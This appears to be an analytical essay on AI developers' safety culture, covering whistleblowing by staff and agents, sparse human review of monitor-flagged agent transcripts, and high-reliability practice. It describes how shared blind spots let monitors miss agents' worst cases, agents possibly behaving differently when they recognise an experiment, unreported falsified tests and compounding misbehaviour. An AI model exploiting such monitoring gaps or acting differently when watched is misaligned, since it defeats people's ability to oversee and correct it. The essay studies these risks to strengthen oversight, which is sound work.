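Companies may lose many of the people who would speak up as AI agents take over their work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. Employees who only supervise agents see less of the work. An agent doesn't risk a promotion by reporting a falsified test, but it may not report one unless its training or instructions lead it to.

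Staff may also talk to each other less. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Questions that used to go to colleagues now went to Claude first, and one person said that junior staff asked for help less often. At OpenAI, researchers post less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding drop-in sessions. This saves time, but people on earlier IT projects learned about risks by talking to each other. A junior engineer's question may also be the first sign that something is wrong.

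Some Anthropic staff also worried about losing the skills they need to judge Claude's work. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning only someone with experience would see the problem. The survey dates from August 2025, when agents did far less, so both effects may have grown since.

The volume of work makes supervision harder still. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This may be a sensible use of their time if those 50 are the worst, but if the monitor has the same blind spots as the agents, the worst cases may never reach a person. A second line of defence is not independent if it consists of copies of the first. Dietterich recommended combining different models so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect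 the whole system. Anthropic has warned that if models fully build their successors, rare cases of misbehaviour could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", The Decoder reports.

Agents could strengthen other parts of risk management, especially consistency. A tired engineer may skip a test, but a company can set up its software to prevent agents from finishing a task without running it. Anthropic has a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. Uber's managers, by contrast, rarely checked the video of operators in the company's test cars.

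Agents also do work that people neglect. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including tedious testing and documentation. Ethics staff at other technology companies have often complained that nobody had time for such tests. The extra documentation is less clearly useful, since an agent can fill in a risk register faster than a person can, but this doesn't help if nobody reads it.

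Experiments become easier, too. A company can give the same task to 1,000 copies of an agent, plant a falsified test result, and tell half of them about a reporting channel. Comparing how many in each half report the falsified result would show the channel's effect, perhaps within a day. The finding might not hold for the next model, and agents that recognise the experiment might behave differently in real work.

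*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. False alarms would be a serious problem. If agents wrongly reported one decision in 100,000, a company whose agents made a billion decisions a month would receive 10,000 false reports a month. Its staff might soon ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 error emails.

### Whether high reliability can be copied

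Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and AI systems working together in high-risk settings must meet the standard of high reliability organisations. The US Navy had already adopted these organisations' practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of the ships, the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers at these events might have time to check every match, but an officer confronting someone with a gun would not. For a frontier AI developer, the same principle would mean giving agents no more high-risk work than people can properly oversee.

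Dietterich's most ambitious proposal is to have AI monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, with the power to halt operations. This might catch drift that insiders no longer notice. But employees who know that software is assessing their attitude may learn to look vigilant, as the phone factory's workers learned to look obedient.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares high reliability habits, such as preoccupation with failure, with the norms it proposes for researchers. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies high reliability principles to the design of AI agents. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that outsiders could judge a developer's safety culture much as the nuclear industry does, where teams of international experts observe a plant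 at work, interview and survey its staff, and examine its past decisions. Regulators could require AI developers to undergo similar reviews.

Kroll and colleagues draw on high reliability research, but they warn against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system, a comparison they take from the scholar Susan Silbey. A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already agreed to accept the cost. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about appointing official critics. In experiments, people told to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues knew the dissent was only a role.

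A developer could therefore copy the form of all five high reliability habits without becoming safer. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. They base this on the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

The two sides agree that companies should study near misses and listen to dissenters. They disagree about how much these practices help if a company's leaders haven't first given up some power. Kroll and colleagues have the stronger argument, because NASA held open, adversarial reviews before the Challenger launch and launched anyway. Dietterich's proposals could still help if leaders agree in advance that certain warnings will stop work. A developer could show that its leaders had agreed to this by publishing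 how often employees had halted a training run or launch, and how often executives had overruled them.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is not so new that safety science must start again. Ziosi and colleagues show that some established methods fit AI badly. For example, engineers often look for hazards by asking how each part of a system could fail, which works best if the system is bounded and predictable. The Ziosi review is good evidence that AI companies cannot simply borrow older industries' ways of measuring risk. But it deliberately leaves out communication, monitoring and record-keeping, so it offers little evidence on whether companies can borrow those industries' ways of organising people.

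High reliability organisations learn by repeating similar operations many times. An aircraft carrier's crew lands so many planes that it can learn from small mistakes how to avoid large ones. A frontier AI developer also has plenty of small mistakes to study, because its agents make so many decisions. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the company may learn a lot about careless agents, but nothing about how a stranger might use a model to build a weapon. High reliability methods should therefore carry over best to supervising agents inside the company, and least to rare misuse by people outside it.
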